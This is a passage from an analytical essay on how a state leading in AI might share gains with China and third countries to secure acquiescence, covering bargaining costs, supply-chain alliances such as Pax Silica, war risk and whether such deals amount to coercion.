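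Near that threshold, even gifts of food could end the lead. In an intelligence explosion, however, the technology gap widens by itself, and giving away consumer goods would hardly slow that widening. The leader could then afford to be generous with money but would lose a great deal by sharing its methods.

### Reassurance costs the leader its dominance

Consumer goods preserve the lead best, but they can still reduce it. If the United States supplied China with food and clothing, China could move workers and machines from making those goods to making robots. For example, if China produced 100 units of output and consumed 40, American gifts that replaced all 40 would let it invest 100 units instead of 60. The gifts that would help China's industry least are things China couldn't have made itself, such as a cure for a currently incurable disease.

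Gifts might also weaken the rival's own efforts to develop AI. Sytsma suggests that if a leader exports AI-intensive products to a follower, the follower may have less reason to develop its own. A Chinese hospital with free access to the best American medical AI wouldn't need a Chinese version. But the Chinese government's preference for domestic chips suggests that it would try to prevent this.

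Giving a rival capital or technology erodes the lead much faster. Factories add directly to what the rival can invest, and training methods raise the return on everything it already has. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a leading state may refuse to cooperate even on safety, because the results, or the knowledge and resources shared along the way, could improve its rival's capabilities relative to its own.

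The rival would have the opposite preference. In the second row of the table, after 20 years the rival would produce only about 4 percent of joint output. It would be very rich by present standards, but more than 70 percent of its income would come from the leader and would disappear if the payments stopped. In the third row, it would produce almost a quarter of joint output in its own factories. The gifts that would reassure a rival most are those it could keep and build on if the leader broke its word, but the leader would lose most of its dominance by giving them.

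A leader that wanted to be beyond challenge would have failed, but one that mainly wanted to be rich might accept this result. In the third row, the leader's output after ten years would be 46 percent lower than if it had paid nothing, though still thousands of times higher than at the start.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep more of its lead but give up its ability to "trample" its adversaries, by which they mean using overwhelming power to threaten a country's survival. The United States could remain far richer than China while making itself unable to destroy the Chinese state. Patell and Guest point out that at times during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. An American president would also lose something by breaking the promise, since the United States would have to rule as a tyrant when it could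 have been admired for its prosperity. They doubt that this alone would make the promise credible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when each believes its survival is at stake. If that is right, a rival would want power of its own, whatever the leader promised. Mazarr also thinks that confidence in one's own technological position does more to prevent war than threats do. A Chinese strategist who agreed with Mazarr would have to reject any offer that left China decisively behind.

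If the leader did give up the power to trample its rival, it could have a decisive economic advantage without a decisive strategic one. The rival could never catch up, but the leader couldn't dictate how it was governed. Acquiescence that depends on this restraint therefore gives the leader less than the complete world domination Bostrom describes, even if the economic gap grows forever.

### Winning over third states first

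A leader might hope to pay its main rival less by winning over all the other countries first. If the leader secured their chips, minerals and markets, the rival could no longer organise an embargo. An alliance with them could also give the leader the majority of world output that Davidson thinks it needs.

These countries have a lot to offer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that the United States has many of the leading companies in chip design, software and cloud computing, but relies heavily on Asia to make and package chips and to supply memory and electronics. Chipmakers can't approve alternative suppliers quickly, so a cut in supplies would do immediate harm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some parts of the chain, including lithography (printing circuits onto silicon), depend on a single supplier.

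Suppliers of essential parts can each demand a high price. Suppose three countries each make one such part, and the finished chips are worth 100 a year to the leader. Losing any one supplier would cost the leader the whole 100, so each could ask for most of it. Together they might ask for almost 300, so negotiations could easily stall.

A counter-offer from the rival would raise the price further. Suppose a country's exclusive cooperation is worth 40 a year to the leader and 25 to the rival. If only the leader bids, it might secure that cooperation for 5, enough to make up for the country's lost trade. If the rival bids too, the leader has to offer slightly more than 25.

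The leader and the rival may each also pay to keep the third state from cooperating with the other. If the state's cooperation is worth 40 to the leader and 25 to the rival, and each counts every unit the other gains as half a unit lost, the rival will bid up to 45 (25 plus half of 40) and the leader up to 52.5 (40 plus half of 25). The leader wins by paying a little over 45, which is more than the 40 it gets from the state's cooperation. The third state collects most of the benefit of the rivalry and may put some of the money into its own AI industry.

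Washington and Beijing are already competing for third states. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, had 24 member countries by June, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newcomers included Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Pax Silica's declaration isn't legally binding, and France has called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

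In August, a month after China announced its own AI partnerships, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement. The draft warned them that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. In November, ten countries including the United States and India agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

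Many of these countries would rather deal with both powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that joining a bloc is hard to reverse, because a country has to adopt its standards, change its regulations and rebuild its supply chains. Delay can therefore be sensible. South Korea, for example, used temporary exemptions from American export controls to gain time for investment decisions worth billions of dollars. By remaining useful to both sides, it gave each of them more to lose from coercing it and more reason to accommodate it. A leader that demanded exclusive loyalty would have to compensate South Korea for giving up this position.

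Access to AI models may not be enough to win over such countries. According to GovAI, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. The leader would have to offer something that wasn't already free, such as chips, data centres or protection. Each of these would strengthen the recipient, so an ally that invested what it received could limit the leader's dominance just as a rival could. The alliance might grow faster than the rest of the world while the leader's share of the alliance shrank.

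### Isolation could provoke an attack

Winning over third states could backfire by leading the main rival to attack. It would lose its economic leverage but keep its missiles and hackers, so an attack would become its best remaining way to obtain better terms. It would also have reason to attack before its suppliers changed sides, because it would gain less from a conflict afterward. Mazarr notes that great powers that feared economic, technological and military subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

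Suppose the rival could secure 80 a year by sabotage now but only 40 once the leader's alliance was complete. The leader might plan to wait and then offer 50, but if the rival foresaw this, it would prefer sabotage now. The leader could prevent the sabotage by guaranteeing the rival 80 before approaching the third states, but then the leader would save nothing by isolating the rival.

Stalin responded to the Marshall Plan by tightening control of his bloc instead of attacking, so isolation doesn't have to end in war. But he didn't expect the United States to outgrow the Soviet Union a hundredfold within 20 years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Washington goads Beijing into racing, it could lose or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, and either country could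 lose control of its AI. A campaign to surround China with hostile suppliers could do a lot to convince Beijing that the race was real.

The leader could reduce this danger by buying reliable supplies for itself without asking third states to stop trading with China. This would protect the leader from an embargo without threatening its rival with one. It would also be cheaper, since South Korea could keep its Chinese customers. But the rival would keep its access to chips and markets, which would leave it better able to catch up.

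### Has a rival that accepts inferiority been coerced?

Suppose China accepts the payments, knowing that it will never again be a serious competitor. On one view, China has not been coerced, because the United States became richer without attacking anyone, made an offer it had no duty to make, and left China better off than China would have been if it had refused. *Coercive Cooperation* goes further and defends strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit, as long as the aim isn't to force concessions. If only fear and habit kept two governments from a deal that would benefit both, pressure to negotiate might harm neither.

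The opposing view is that China has yielded. It accepts because refusing would leave it poor and powerless compared with the leader, whose own decisions created that alternative. The payments make the surrender more comfortable, but China would still refuse if it were strong enough.

Whether the payments are an offer or a threat depends on what China could have expected without them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that we tell threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the normal course of events. He imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and promises to stop if the slave performs some task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens to the slave, but a threat compared with what the owner owes him. The payments are an offer if the United States was entitled to build AI as quickly as it could, but they look more like a threat if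 China had a right not to face overwhelming power that it had no say in creating.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Some states wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference that drafted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration, which did not make the resulting treaties void. A treaty that China signed because it was falling behind economically would therefore be valid, while one it signed because the United States threatened to attack might not be.

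A lead is also easier to justify if it came from better research than if it depended on denying China chips. If Washington cut off China's suppliers and then offered to make up for the loss, it would be asking China to acquiesce in return for relief from harm that Washington had caused. Aschenbrenner's plan is open to this objection because he would impose safety norms on countries that refused the deal.

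Consent from a government also isn't consent from everyone it governs. Chinese leaders might accept a payment that kept them in power but left their successors unable to renegotiate, so later generations would inherit both the money and the inferior position.

How the rival sees its choice could affect how long the deal lasts. In 1842, after losing the First Opium War, China ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain in perpetuity. Chinese governments came to regard the agreement as one of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers had forced on them, and Beijing recovered the island in 1997, when Britain was no longer strong enough to keep it. A China that felt it had yielded to the United States might also wait for a chance to reverse the bargain, though that chance would never come if the American lead had become decisive.
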